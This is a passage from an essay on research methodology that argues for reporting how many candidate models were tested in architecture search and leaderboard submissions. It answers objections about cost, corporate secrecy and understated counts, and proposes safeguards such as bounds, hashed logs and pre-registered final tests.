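Conferences can enforce a better checklist question. NeurIPS now desk-rejects papers that lack its checklist, so one added line about the number of candidates would reach every author who submits there.

### Cost, secrecy and understated counts

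A candidate count requires only a record of experiments already run, though some researchers will still object to another form. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* concedes in its summary that following all 14 of its practices will not always be feasible, but several of those practices require new experiments. The record of candidates is small, since 500 losses at 5 kilobytes each take up 2.5 megabytes. Some systems, such as the one built by Du and colleagues, need it anyway. Keeping poor records can lead to more work, as Li and colleagues found when they had to retrain nine winners.

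Companies have a stronger objection, because detailed logs could reveal unreleased work. LMArena argues that testing under codenames helps developers learn what to release. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. A count alone would reveal much less than those scores. An upper bound is enough for a Bonferroni correction, so a company could write "fewer than 500" and let readers correct for 500. It could also give the full log to an outside auditor and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

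Counts are easy to understate, sometimes by accident. Singh and colleagues found four private variants from Cohere, all from their own experiments, while LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Both numbers may be right, since LMArena's count covers a longer period and includes vision models. A count is therefore useful only with the dates, tasks and stages it covers. Small errors in the count matter little, since selection bias grows slowly as the count rises.

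Deliberate understatement is harder to prevent. Software can number each candidate before scoring it, so that a deleted entry leaves a visible gap, and the compute total provides a second check. Neither would reveal an unreported search run on other machines. Honest researchers may also worry that reporting "250 candidates" looks worse than giving no count. Reviewers can remove the incentive to omit the count by assuming that a missing count is as large as the available compute allows.

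A fresh confirmation score remains the best protection against a false count. Researchers could still run several confirmations and publish only the best, so they should publicly post a dated plan for the final test before starting it.
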